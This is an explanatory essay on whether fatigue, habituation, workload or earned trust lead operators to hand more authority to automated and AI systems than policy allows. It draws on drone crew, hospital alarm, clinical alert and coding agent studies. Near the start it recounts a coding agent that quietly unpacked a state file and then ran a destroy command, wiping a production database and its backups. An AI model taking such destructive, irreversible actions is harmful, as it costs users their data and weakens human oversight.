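# Operator fatigue and unsanctioned delegation to AI systems

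## What unsanctioned delegation is and how fatigue might cause it

Unsanctioned delegation happens when an operator gives an automated or AI system more authority than the policy in force allows, openly or in effect. The operator is whoever is responsible for supervising the system while it works, such as a drone pilot, a nurse on a ward full of monitors, an air traffic controller, or a programmer whose AI assistant runs commands. Employers and regulators count on operators to catch the system's mistakes, and psychologists have studied since the 1940s how long people can keep up that kind of watching. Fatigue could plausibly lead operators to give up authority they are supposed to keep, but this is harder to confirm than it seems.

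A case from 2026 shows why. On the evening of 26 February, Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course community DataTalks.Club, was moving a website to Amazon's cloud with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent (an AI system that edits files and runs commands to carry out software tasks). According to his account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, in his newsletter alexeyondata, he started at about 10 p.m. He was using Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and lists what it has built in a "state file". He had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform began building everything a second time. He stopped it, told the agent to delete the duplicates, and fetched the old file. Without his noticing, the agent unpacked the file into the working folder. It then wrote that it would run "terraform destroy", a command that deletes whatever the state file lists. That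 seemed logical to him, and he let it go ahead. By about 11 p.m. the live database was gone, along with two and a half years of students' homework and all the automatic backups. Amazon found a hidden copy and restored it a day later.

Grigorev's disastrous approval came late at night, but the case is not evidence that fatigue caused it or that the delegation was unsanctioned. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he does not attribute the approval to tiredness. He says that he had the agent in a mode that skips permission prompts (the requests an agent makes for the user's approval before it acts), that he saw the destroy command coming, and that his remaining problem is overconfidence in his Terraform skills. He also worked alone, so he had no employer's rule to break.

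### What counts as unsanctioned

An operator can delegate more to an AI system than a policy allows by switching off a check that the policy requires. For example, a programmer might turn off an agent's permission prompts on a machine where the employer requires them.

Operators can also leave the check on but approve things without examining them, which is nominal approval. An Amazon engineer told Fortune (2026) that people had come to rely on AI so much that "essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether", at a time when companies were pressing engineers to produce more code with AI tools. If company policy requires review, an unread approval is unsanctioned delegation because it leaves the decision to the AI, as disabling the prompt would.

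Or the operator can take the work to an unapproved tool, such as a personal chatbot account. People usually call this shadow AI.

These behaviours leave different traces, so some are harder to count than others. A disabled check shows up in a settings file, while shadow AI may leave nothing in the employer's records. A nominal approval produces the same record as a careful one, so an investigator needs other evidence that the operator reviewed the request, such as how long it stayed open or whether the operator caught a planted error.

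Auto-approve, a setting that lets an agent act without permission prompts, needs particular care because it is often an ordinary product feature. Anthropic's documentation describes several modes for Claude Code. In manual mode, the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In "bypassPermissions" mode, it almost never asks. In "auto mode", a separate model reviews the agent's actions and allows or blocks them in place of a human. That model's default list of blocked actions includes the command that destroyed Grigorev's database. Recent versions start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode unless the user or the organisation has chosen otherwise. OpenAI's agent, Codex, has a comparable setting called "full access mode". Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux as saying that most reports of unexpectedly deleted files came from users running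 this mode without protective isolation.

A developer who lets an agent run without asking for approval may be doing what the vendor designed and the employer wants. It is unsanctioned only if a rule forbids it. Administrators can build that rule into Anthropic's software by disabling both bypassPermissions and auto mode through centrally managed settings. In its documentation, Anthropic also advises users to keep bypassPermissions for isolated environments where the agent can do no damage, but this advice is binding only if an employer adopts it.

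### Tired, bored or used to it

The word "fatigue" covers several conditions, and people often also use it for one that isn't fatigue. Sleep-loss fatigue is impairment from too little sleep or from working at the time of night when the body is least alert. For example, an engineer supervising a coding agent as it updates a company's servers might misread a file path at four in the morning, after three hours' sleep, and approve the wrong deletion.

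Even after a good night's sleep, an operator's attention sags by the fourth hour of reading an AI agent's changes one after another. This is time-on-task fatigue, the decline in attention or effort that comes from continuing one task for a long time. It can also set in when there is almost nothing to do. If the agent runs all afternoon without requiring her input, the monotony of watching wears her down, and this form of time-on-task fatigue is called passive fatigue.

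The same operator, rested at nine in the morning, can still approve a request to run the test suite before reading it if she has already approved it two hundred times. This is habituation, a weakened response to a repeated signal, and it happens to rested people as well as tired ones. Sleep would have helped her at four in the morning, a break would help with the long run of reviews, and some activity would help with the silent agent, but none of these would make the next test request look new.

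The classic demonstration of time-on-task decline comes from the Second World War. British airborne radar observers searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines missed more blips as a flight wore on, although they were well trained and had strong reasons to try. At the Royal Air Force's request, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem with a laboratory version of the job, and he published the work in 1948. Shalev describes the set-up in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. Participants watched a pointer move around a blank white surface in equal steps, one per second. Twelve times in every twenty minutes, or about once in a hundred steps, the pointer skipped a step, and the participant had to report it. Some participants watched for one hour, others for two hours, and others for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

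Detections fell after the first thirty minutes and stayed down, a pattern psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Shalev describes the fall as drastic, but the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports a more modest one, with accuracy dropping by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then declining slowly over the rest of the two hours. The break restored performance fully. A telephone message urging the participant to try harder also improved it sharply for a time, while a warning that an aircraft was entering a "danger zone" had no effect. A telephone message would not relieve purely physical exhaustion, so some of the decline must have been in effort or interest.

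Researchers still disagree about what exactly declines. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, sets out the possibilities using signal detection theory, which distinguishes an observer's sensitivity (how well they can tell a signal from background) from their criterion (how much evidence they want before reporting one). An observer who misses more signals may have become less sensitive, become more reluctant to report, or stopped looking. Two studies from 1963 reached conflicting results, one finding a stricter criterion and the other a loss of sensitivity, and later work has not settled the matter. The National Academies' chapter adds that observers may become more reluctant because they have learned, correctly, how rare the signals are. If so, part of the decrement is a reasonable adjustment to experience rather than fatigue.

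Mackworth's clock task is more like watching a silent agent than answering permission prompts. His participants could lapse by doing nothing, but a prompt stops the work until someone responds, and the easy response is to approve.

### Relying too much on a machine

Research on automation describes operators' failures in terms that don't assume tiredness. A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey covers two of them, complacency and automation bias. Complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. Automation bias means following an automated recommendation instead of checking the evidence. An engineer is complacent if she rarely opens the test results even though the agent misreports them every week. If the agent recommends releasing the code and she does so without looking at results that show a failure, that is automation bias, and acting on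 the wrong recommendation is a commission error. Grigorev made one when he accepted the destroy command. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that the two failures overlap and that both depend on attention. In the experiments they reviewed, complacency appeared mainly when other tasks competed for the operator's attention, which can happen when the operator is wide awake.

Two older terms, misuse and disuse, come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is overreliance on automation, which leads to poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation, and they found that false alarms commonly cause it. A single act can involve both. A developer who turns off a tiresome permission prompt is disusing a warning system and also giving the agent more authority.

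Unsanctioned delegation differs from misuse because it depends on what the policy allows, not on whether the reliance is excessive. A person who relies on a reliable tool may still be breaking a rule, and the rules may permit more reliance on a tool than its reliability justifies.

### From tiredness to a broken policy

Fatigue can cause unsanctioned delegation only if the work tires the operator, the tired operator checks less or hands over more than they would when rested, and this behaviour goes beyond what the policy in force allows.

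To show that the work tires people, a researcher needs a measure of tiredness that does not depend on the lapse, such as hours slept, time since the shift began, a reaction-time test, or a sleepiness rating taken before the lapse. Without one, the argument is circular, because the careless approval is used as proof of the exhaustion that is supposed to explain it.

The step from tiredness to weaker checking is the hardest to establish. It requires comparing tired and rested people on the same task with an equally reliable system, and measuring checking directly, such as by whether they opened the evidence or caught errors the experimenter had planted. Experiments of this kind have produced conflicting results. A high approval rate is not a substitute for these direct measures. Unless' *Approval is not oversight* (2026) cites an Anthropic announcement that users approve 97 percent of Claude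 Code's permission prompts, but a fully alert reviewer would also approve nearly all of them if nearly every request were harmless.

Showing that an operator's behaviour exceeded policy requires a rule that existed at the time and a record of what the operator did. The rule is often missing. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, in which only 14 percent said their organisations had clearly defined and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey and has an interest in the result, but even if the figure were several times higher, there would still be many workplaces where nobody could say whether a skimmed review broke a rule.

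Ideally, all of this evidence would come from the same people doing the same work. Instead, it comes from sleepy drone crews, distracted students in a laboratory and developers with auto-approve switched on. The evidence from each group may support one part of the argument without showing that tiredness has ever led anyone to break a policy.

### Four explanations and their remedies

Exhaustion is one of four explanations for why operators give systems too much authority. Lost sleep, long hours or monotony may have made them less able or willing to check. They may also have become habituated, having seen so many harmless warnings that they no longer respond to them. A third explanation is how the work is organised, since short staffing, tight deadlines or poor tools may make the forbidden shortcut the practical way to get the job done. Finally, operators may trust the system because it has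 been right so often that checking it no longer seems worth the effort.

Each explanation suggests a different remedy. If exhaustion is to blame, shorter shifts, breaks and protected sleep should restore checking. They would do little about habituation, which calls for fewer and more informative warnings. If the organisation of the work is at fault, the employer has to supply people, time or an approved tool that does what the unapproved one does. If the AI has earned the operator's trust, the operator may be right and the policy out of date. It would then be sensible to relax the rule for routine actions and concentrate human attention on the few where a mistake would be serious.

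More than one explanation can apply to the same operator. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission prompts and heard all four explanations. One participant said that reading and approving each request "really is exhausting". Another had worried about permissions at first, but the requests were always similar and "after that, I stopped caring". A third, with three hours to deliver, was "not going to read anything". Two participants largely stopped watching an agent closely once it had performed reliably several times, and one of them was the person who had stopped caring. Habituation and earned trust therefore both affected the same developer, and an observer would see a quick click on "allow" in either case. Salerno and colleagues warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a settled preference, since people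 may approve requests out of habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving.

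## Exhaustion and boredom as the cause: drone crews

Tired people usually keep doing the most important part of their job and save effort on the rest. If they save effort by checking an automated system less, exhaustion could lead them to hand over authority without deciding to. This is the best argument for exhaustion as a cause, and it comes from a general theory of work under strain. US Air Force drone crews are an obvious group to test it on because they have watched automated aircraft around the clock for years.

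### Hockey's compensatory control model

The British psychologist Robert Hockey published his compensatory control model in 1997 to explain why noise, overload and lost sleep often do little visible damage to people's performance on their main task. In the model, a person at work has several goals, each with a standard. Under ordinary conditions, they notice when a result falls short and correct it with little effort, as a driver does when staying in lane.

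Tiredness makes those corrections harder. Results fall further short, or keeping them up takes more effort than usual, and the person feels the extra effort. They can try harder, which maintains performance but causes strain and more fatigue, or they can hold their effort steady and accept a lower standard.

Most people try harder on the main goal and let standards slip on lesser ones, such as keeping records or watching a gauge that seldom moves. They also switch to strategies that take less effort. A tired operator in a chemical plant, for example, may wait for an alarm and react to it, while a fresher one would keep track of the plant's condition and anticipate trouble. Hockey called such hidden losses latent decrements, because the main task can look normal until an emergency requires something the person has stopped doing. The preference for easy methods can also outlast the work that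 caused it, so someone at the end of a long day may choose an easier method for a new task even if it is riskier.

An engineer supervising a coding agent at four in the morning might mainly want to finish a server update before customers log on. Checking each command matters less to her and takes more effort, since she has to open the relevant files, remember the paths and work out what the command will do. Approving it takes one keystroke. The model suggests that she will keep the update on track and check less. As long as the agent is right, the update will look as good as if she had checked everything. If answering the approval requests is also tiring her, turning on auto-approve would save even more effort. Where her employer requires review, approving commands unchecked and turning on auto-approve are both unsanctioned delegation.

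The prediction depends on how she ranks her goals, though. If she sees catching the agent's mistakes as the job itself, the model implies that she will keep checking and neglect something else, perhaps her notes or email. Delegating can also take effort, because she may have to change a setting or explain the task more fully. Under Hockey's model, reduced checking is therefore plausible but not certain, and the model doesn't specify how tired someone must be before it starts.

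### Predator and Reaper crews

The Predator and its larger successor, the Reaper, are armed surveillance aircraft that crews fly by remote control. Each crew has a pilot and a sensor operator, who runs the cameras and aims the laser that guides weapons. They sit together in a ground control station in the United States while the aircraft circles over another continent. A Predator can stay over a target for up to 24 hours, so the crews work in shifts.

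Thompson, Lopez and colleagues tested 28 people from a Predator squadron at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada in April and May 2005 for *Effects of Shift Work and Sustained Operations* (2006). The participants were 12 pilots, 13 sensor operators and three intelligence staff. The squadron had been flying continuously for more than 1,000 days. Its day, evening and night shifts each lasted eight and a half hours, and the night shift ran from 10:30 p.m. to 7 a.m. The pilots changed shifts every week or two, and the sensor operators changed every 90 days.

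Participants took the same tests before and after a shift. In a ten-minute test in which they pressed a button whenever a number appeared, their average response slowed by 11 percent and their slowest responses by 18 percent. Participants on the night shift slowed the most. In mental arithmetic, participants produced 5 percent fewer correct answers per minute, but their accuracy did not fall significantly. Thompson and colleagues describe this as a tendency to preserve accuracy by giving up speed, the kind of trade-off one would expect from Hockey's model.

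The pilots also flew a simulator, in which they had to change altitude, heading and airspeed together at steady rates. After a shift they controlled altitude slightly better than before, perhaps because of practice, and heading about as well, but their airspeed errors nearly tripled. The Predator's display shows how fast altitude and heading are changing, but pilots have to work out the change in airspeed, so performance fell on the part of the task that took the most thought. Airspeed control is critical in landing. If the same thing happens when people supervise automation, they may do fewer of the checks that are hardest to do, regardless of how important those checks are.

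Tiredness was widespread in the squadron. Based on the study's questionnaire, 54 percent of participants potentially met the criteria for shift work sleep disorder, compared with 7 percent of a reference group who flew aboard the E-3B Sentry, a crewed radar plane. Every pilot and sensor operator was within the Air Force's flying-hour limits.

Long hours in front of screens can't fully explain the drone crews' fatigue. *A Survey of Fatigue in Selected United States Air Force Shift Worker Populations* (Thompson and Tvaryanas, 2006) covered 172 people who flew or maintained Predators and Sentries. The Predator personnel were more tired than the Sentry personnel, and this was as true of the mechanics as of the crews, even though mechanics don't spend their shifts monitoring a video feed. Thompson and Tvaryanas suspected that workload or staffing was the cause. The number of hours people said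 they slept did not predict how tired they felt.

The Nellis squadron then changed its schedule. Its pilots had been working five days, taking one off, working five more and taking three off, with a new shift every week. Under the new plan, crews worked six days, took three off and changed shifts monthly, which should have given their body clocks more time to adjust. *A Resurvey of Shift Work-Related Fatigue* (Tvaryanas, Platte and colleagues, 2008) reports a December 2006 survey of 66 pilots and sensor operators, which found no overall improvement. Nearly half scored above 10 out of 24 on the Epworth Sleepiness Scale, a measure of how likely a person is to doze off in situations such as reading or sitting in traffic. Scores above 10 are high enough to raise concern about job performance. The researchers added a question about dozing off in the control station during a period of high boredom,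 and about 40 percent of the crew rated their chance as moderate or high.

Tvaryanas and colleagues also simulated other schedules and found none likely to work better than the one in use. They concluded that the root problem was too few people. The squadron had 6.8 crews for each control station, while the Air Force required 12. The crews were exhausted partly because the squadron was short-staffed, so it is hard to separate exhaustion from short staffing as the cause here.

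Later surveys covered many more people and relied on self-reports. Between 2009 and 2011, Air Force researchers surveyed more than 800 drone pilots and sensor operators. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, 46 percent of Predator and Reaper pilots and 41 percent of sensor operators reported high operational stress. The Los Angeles Times article *Stress of combat reaches drone crews* (2012) adds that 29 percent of the pilots reported emotional exhaustion or burnout. The researchers attributed the stress mainly to long hours, frequent shift changes, low staffing and the tedium of watching sensor feeds, and less to seeing combat. High stress does not necessarily indicate fatigue, however, since well-rested pilots can also be highly stressed.

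Burnout is another related condition. Ouma, Chappelle and Salinas surveyed 426 Predator and Reaper operators for *Facets of Occupational Burnout* (2011) and found high emotional exhaustion in 26 percent of active-duty crew and 14 percent of National Guard and Reserve crew. High cynicism was also more common on active duty, at 16 percent against 7. Ouma and colleagues define cynicism as declining enthusiasm and "increasing complacency to work". This is not necessarily the complacency that automation researchers study, because the questionnaire items concern attitudes to the job, and a disenchanted operator may still check the instruments.

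The most detailed account of a long shift comes from a Reaper squadron in Special Operations Command that had moved from 8-hour to 12-hour shifts, with five days on and two off. Scheiman, Chappelle and Sanford (2018), in *U.S. Air Force Special Operations Command Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operator Fatigue Levels*, surveyed 72 of its crew before and after missions and interviewed them in between. After a mission, 62 percent of pilots and 38 percent of sensor operators said they were very or extremely fatigued. Crew members also rated their performance through the shift from −3 to 3, where 0 was their average. On the morning shift, the mean rating peaked at 1.9 three hours in, returned to 0 by the ninth hour and ended at −1.1. On the evening shift, it ended at −1.5.

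Two findings from the interviews fit Hockey's model well. Tired crew members told Scheiman and colleagues that they lost the ability and motivation to do administrative work, which is a lesser goal than flying. Some of those who said their performance held up also said they coped by becoming very focused on the task.

### Boredom

Several of the Reaper crew said that adrenaline held off fatigue during critical moments in an operation, and that they became tired during lulls. The tiredness during lulls is passive fatigue, and drone work offers plenty of opportunity for it. In the 2005 study, 92 percent of pilots and 62 percent of sensor operators rated their work as at least moderately boring. The more bored participants reacted more slowly, but they were already slower before the shift began, and their boredom did not predict how much they slowed during it. It is therefore unclear whether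 boredom caused the slower reactions.

Missy Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, studied boredom more directly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In an experiment that MIT News describes, participants supervised four simulated drones for four hours, choosing areas for them to search and responding when they found targets. Algorithms planned the drones' routes, but imperfectly. The simulation was deliberately quiet and required human input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on the participant's group.

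Participants' attention declined over the four hours, and they were distracted for almost half of the session. The best performer was attentive for most of it, but some people did well despite being distracted nearly a third of the time. Cummings's group did not find that low workload necessarily harmed performance, and moderate distraction may have helped by keeping people alert between events. Because nobody pays attention all the time, Cummings focused on whether people could pay enough attention at the right moments.

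Her group then tested whether auditory alerts could draw participants' attention back to the task. Each participant completed two four-hour sessions, one with alerts and one without. The alerts seemed useful for people who were distracted for much of the session, but may not have suited those who could stay attentive without them.

The experiment provides evidence about attention and mission performance, but it does not establish that a bored participant would accept a poor route that a fresher one would have rejected. An employer who requires continuous monitoring might still call the time these participants spent distracted a form of delegation, since the algorithms kept running unsupervised.

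### What the crews delegated

These studies of Predator and Reaper crews measured sleepiness, mood, stress, burnout, reaction time, arithmetic and simulated flying, but not how much authority the crews gave to automation. None of them recorded how often crews left the aircraft on autopilot when they should have been flying it, tested whether crews noticed a fault planted in an automated system, or compared what crews did with a rule about what the automation was allowed to do.

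The studies give good evidence that the work tires people, and the 2005 tests are reasonable evidence that a shift makes them slower and worse at demanding mental work. A slower operator is probably a worse checker. But the studies leave a large gap in the argument because they don't show whether she also chooses to check less, or hands over decisions she would otherwise keep. Testing that requires experiments on reliance itself, such as those in which volunteers supervise several simulated drones and can accept or reject the automation's advice.

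The interviews in the Reaper squadron are the closest thing to field evidence on this question. Scheiman and colleagues examined in some detail how crews coped with fatigue, and they report caffeine, nicotine, sleep, exercise, walking around and blue lighting in the control station. About two-thirds of the crew used caffeine during missions. Relying more on the automation is not among the reported strategies. This is weak evidence against the exhaustion explanation, because the researchers did not set out to ask about automation, and crew members might hesitate to tell an Air Force interviewer that they broke a rule.

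These crews may also have had little to hand over. Ouma and colleagues note that although parts of a flight are automated, the pilot has to manoeuvre the aircraft manually to release weapons, position it for surveillance, avoid bad weather and deal with equipment failures. A pilot who must fly a strike by hand cannot simply approve an algorithm's version of it, however tired she is. A programmer with an auto-approve setting can delegate much more easily. If exhaustion does lead people to delegate, the effect should be clearest where delegation takes a single click, which was often not the case in the Predator and Reaper of those years.

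This also limits how far the American studies apply to newer drones. They cover long surveillance flights from 2004 to 2017. Many of the attack drones in Ukraine fly for minutes, and some can steer themselves through the last stretch to a target after the pilot has selected it. Their pilots may be at least as exhausted and have more to delegate, but a finding about drowsiness in a Nevada control station doesn't show how these pilots use automated steering.

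### When commanders permit the shortcut

Military organisations can also relax a rule officially, and the result may look like a tired crew cutting corners. In the Reaper squadron, leaders waived the rest rules so that crews could keep up with the demand for missions. Crews who flew under those waivers were short of rest but were not breaking the rules.

The same distinction applies to AI systems that recommend targets. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. One of his sources, all of whom were intelligence officers, said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was male. That comes close to nominal approval, as the term is used here. But Abraham also reported that the army had given officers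 sweeping permission to adopt the system's lists, without requiring them to examine the intelligence behind each name. His sources said commanders pressed them for more targets.

If that account is right, the officers were delegating as much as their commanders allowed, and people higher up, who may have been well rested, decided to accept so little checking. The Israeli military disputed the account and said that its directives required analysts to examine each target independently. If the directives required this and an officer still gave a target only 20 seconds, the approval was unsanctioned. Even then, an investigator would need to know how long the officer had been awake and how he handled targets when rested before blaming exhaustion.

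## Repeated harmless warnings as the cause: hospital alarms

A well-rested nurse may leave an alarm unanswered because the last fifty required no action. Bedside monitors sound when a patient's heart rate, breathing or blood oxygen leaves a set range. Most of these alarms are nonactionable, meaning that they are either false or true but need no response. Hospitals are a good place to test whether repeated harmless warnings stop people from checking, because researchers there have counted the alarms, filmed the nurses and timed their responses.

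### Why most warnings are false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when the event it detects is rare. Suppose a monitor covers 1,000 intervals and something is wrong in five of them. The monitor has a sensitivity of 98 percent, meaning it sounds for 98 percent of real events, and a specificity of 90 percent, meaning it stays silent in 90 percent of uneventful intervals. It will sound for 5 × 0.98 = 4.9 of the real events and for 995 × 0.10 = 99.5 of the uneventful intervals, so only about 5 of its roughly 104 alarms will be real.

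Making the monitor more sensitive hardly changes this, because it already catches nearly everything. Making it more specific changes a great deal.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 90% | 4.9 | 99.5 | 4.7% |
| 100% | 90% | 5.0 | 99.5 | 4.8% |
| 98% | 99% | 4.9 | 10.0 | 33% |

If each check takes two minutes, answering all 104 alarms takes about three and a half hours, or 43 minutes for every real event found. The nurse has other patients who need her. With a 4.7 percent chance that an alarm is real, checking is worth it only if missing a real event would do more than about 21 times as much harm as delaying the other patients' care by two minutes. A cardiac arrest easily meets that standard, but a brief dip in oxygen may not. So a nurse who can tell from the sound, the screen or her knowledge of the patient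 which kind of alarm she is hearing can reasonably leave most of them unanswered.

The danger is the rare serious alarm that resembles the others. A nurse who ignored all 104 alarms would be right 95 percent of the time but would miss every emergency.

### Alarms in intensive care

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, throughout March 2013. The 461 patients set off 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 were audible, or 187 per bed per day, about one every eight minutes. Four nurse scientists then examined 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms of six types and judged 88.8 percent of them false. One patient accounted for 45 percent of the alarms they examined, so the false alarm rate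 could differ in another month.

Many of the true alarms needed no treatment either. Ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers, generally warrants drug treatment in hospital only if it lasts at least 30 seconds. Drew and colleagues found 168 true alarms for it, excluding those from one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode. Only 12 of these alarms were for episodes that lasted that long, and all 12 episodes were life-threatening. They occurred in six patients, five of whom died, three of them under orders not to resuscitate. The units had about 3,500 ventricular tachycardia alarms in total, including false ones, so a nurse who assumed that the next one needed no treatment would almost always have been right.

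An alarm will also often stop if a nurse waits. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) counted 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit, and 87 percent lasted 30 seconds or less, so many would have stopped before a nurse could reach the cot.

These alarm counts don't show how staff responded. In *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013), the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, lists 98 alarm-related events reported between January 2009 and June 2012. Eighty ended in death and 13 in permanent loss of function. In 36 of the 98, someone had inappropriately turned an alarm off. Hospitals report most such events voluntarily, so the figures can't show how common they are or whether they are increasing.

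The Joint Commission names "alarm fatigue" as the most common contributing factor, but it applies the term to clinicians who are both desensitised to the sounds and overwhelmed by information. It also lists inadequate staffing as a factor. In one 2010 case, a man with a head injury had a rising heart rate and falling blood oxygen, but staff responded only after an hour, when he had stopped breathing. They may have stopped noticing the alarms, judged them harmless, or been busy with someone else.

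### Do harmless alarms slow nurses down?

Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 children at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia over 210 hours and had physicians review the alarms. Of the alarms about a patient's condition, 12.9 percent were actionable in intensive care and 1.0 percent on the general ward. The researchers then timed how long nurses took to enter or look into a patient's room when a potentially critical alarm sounded and no clinician was there.

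Nurses responded more slowly when the same patient had produced more nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours. In intensive care, the modelled response time was 2.8 minutes after fewer than 30 such alarms and 8.5 minutes after 80 or more. On the ward, it rose from 7.7 to 15.6 minutes. In the raw ward data, the delay was concentrated in the slowest responses. After 80 or more nonactionable alarms, nurses still answered half of the new ones within 8.3 minutes, slightly faster than after a quiet spell, but a quarter went unanswered for more than 57 minutes, compared with about 18 minutes after a quiet spell. This result rests on only 58 alarms.

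All the filming took place on weekdays between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m., so night work can't explain the slowing. Workload might explain it, since the sample was too small for Bonafide and colleagues to adjust for how busy the nurses were or how ill the children were.

The same group ran a larger study in 2014 and 2015. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), the researchers filmed 38 nurses and 100 children, whose monitors produced 11,745 alarms, only 50 of them actionable. This time the analysis accounted for many other influences, and the number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours no longer made a difference to response time.

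The median response time did grow over a shift, by 15 percent with each hour worked, from 6.1 minutes in the second hour to 14.1 in the eighth, according to McKnight's, a trade publication for long-term care. That looks like time-on-task fatigue, and it is some of the better evidence from a real workplace for the exhaustion explanation. But nurses also get to know their patients during a shift. By the eighth hour, a nurse may respond more slowly because she has learned which child's monitor sounds whenever he kicks.

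Several other results suggest that nurses judged how likely each alarm was to matter. They took 1.2 minutes to respond to alarms for lethal heart rhythms and 10.4 minutes for other conditions. They responded about twice as fast if the patient had already had an alarm that needed intervention. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* adds that nurses responded to actionable alarms in under a minute on average. With so few actionable alarms, that average is not strong evidence that nurses never miss one, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that they had become desensitized to alarms in general.

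Nurses with a single patient also responded faster, in 3.5 minutes compared with 10.6 for those with more than two. Nurses in their first year responded in half the time that more experienced colleagues took, which could reflect either the experienced nurses' habituation over years or their better judgement. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (2025), a survey of 70 nurses at a German hospital, doesn't show which explanation is right. It found no significant difference in self-reported alarm fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer.

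### Overload or desensitisation?

The most direct attempt to separate these mechanisms comes from doctors' offices, where the warnings are messages on a computer. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) began by observing that clinicians override between 49 and 96 percent of these alerts, and that people commonly blame "alert fatigue" without agreeing on what it is.

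There are two proposed explanations for why clinicians ignore alerts. The first is overload, in which clinicians receive more information than they have time or attention to sort, and uninformative alerts make the sorting harder. The second is desensitisation, which is another name for habituation. A clinic would address overload by removing uninformative alerts and simplifying the work, and desensitisation by retiring old alerts or changing how they look.

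The accounts also predict different patterns in the records. Overload would lead clinicians who have more work, more complicated patients or more uninformative alerts to accept fewer of their alerts. Desensitisation would lead clinicians to accept a new alert often at first and less often later.

Ancker and colleagues tested both on the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City from January 2010 to June 2013. The clinicians received 1,266,325 reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and diabetes tests, and 326,203 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. They could not judge over a million alerts by hand, so Ancker and colleagues counted repeats, which earlier research had found tend to carry little information. An alert was a repeat if the same clinician had already received it about the same patient that year. About a quarter of a typical clinician's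 reminders and a third of the drug warnings were repeats.

The amount of work, measured by patients or visits per year, had no detectable effect on how often clinicians accepted reminders. But with each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept a given reminder. At that rate, a clinician who received three more reminders per visit than a colleague would accept them about a third as often. Acceptance also fell by 10 percent for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. The pattern for drug warnings was similar but weaker, since clinicians accepted fewer than 1 percent of them and the rate had little room to fall.

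Six reminders were introduced during the study and stayed in use long enough to test for desensitisation. Acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one of them, a flu vaccination reminder for patients over 65. The decline was probably because more patients had been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. For two others, acceptance rose slowly for six months and then declined slowly, and the remaining three had no clear pattern.

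The data therefore favour overload, particularly from uninformative repeats. Clinicians' responses to repeats support this. They overrode 88 percent of later copies when they had overridden the first reminder, and 52 percent even when they had accepted it. A doctor who has already decided about a patient's vaccination learns nothing from being asked again, so dismissing the repeat may be right, but nobody reviewed whether the overrides were appropriate.

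The evidence against desensitisation is weaker than the evidence for overload. Six reminders is a small sample, and these clinicians were already receiving more than 4,000 reminders a year. They may have become habituated to pop-up messages in general long before the study began, in which case their response rate to a new reminder would have been low from the start, with no early peak to fall from. Ancker and colleagues acknowledge that heavy exposure could have masked desensitisation. They also cite an earlier study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks.

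The study also does not rule out exhaustion. A yearly count of visits is a poor measure of how tired or rushed a doctor was on a particular afternoon, and the records held no information about time pressure or interruptions. Timing may also have mattered. The reminders usually appeared when a clinician opened a patient's chart, and hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) said they quickly dismissed alerts at that moment because they had opened the chart to do something else.

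A recent experiment with AI advice also points to overload. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI adviser. Some participants received advice on every decision, while for others the AI withheld advice on randomly chosen decisions. Among participants who considered themselves knowledgeable, acceptance declined with repeated use, even though the advice was always appropriate and nobody was told whether it had been right. The decline was smaller when the AI sometimes withheld advice. Random withholding could not have improved the remaining advice, so Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to participants having less advice to evaluate. But receiving advice less often would also slow habituation, so the result doesn't rule out habituation as a cause.

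### Removing the harmless alarms

If useless warnings are the problem, removing them should help. Boston Medical Center tried this in a cardiology unit. America's Essential Hospitals' *Sorting Sounds* (2014) reports that the unit's 28 monitored patients had been setting off more than 12,500 audible alarms a day, or about 450 each. According to WRVO (2014), the hospital silenced most low-level "warning" alarms after deciding they did not need a sound, and it let nurses adjust settings for individual patients.

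The hospital also made some alarms louder by raising them to "crisis" level, which requires immediate action. Its data showed that these warnings frequently preceded life-threatening heart rhythms, as Medical Xpress (2014) explains. The hospital was trying to address rare, dangerous events as well as harmless alarms.

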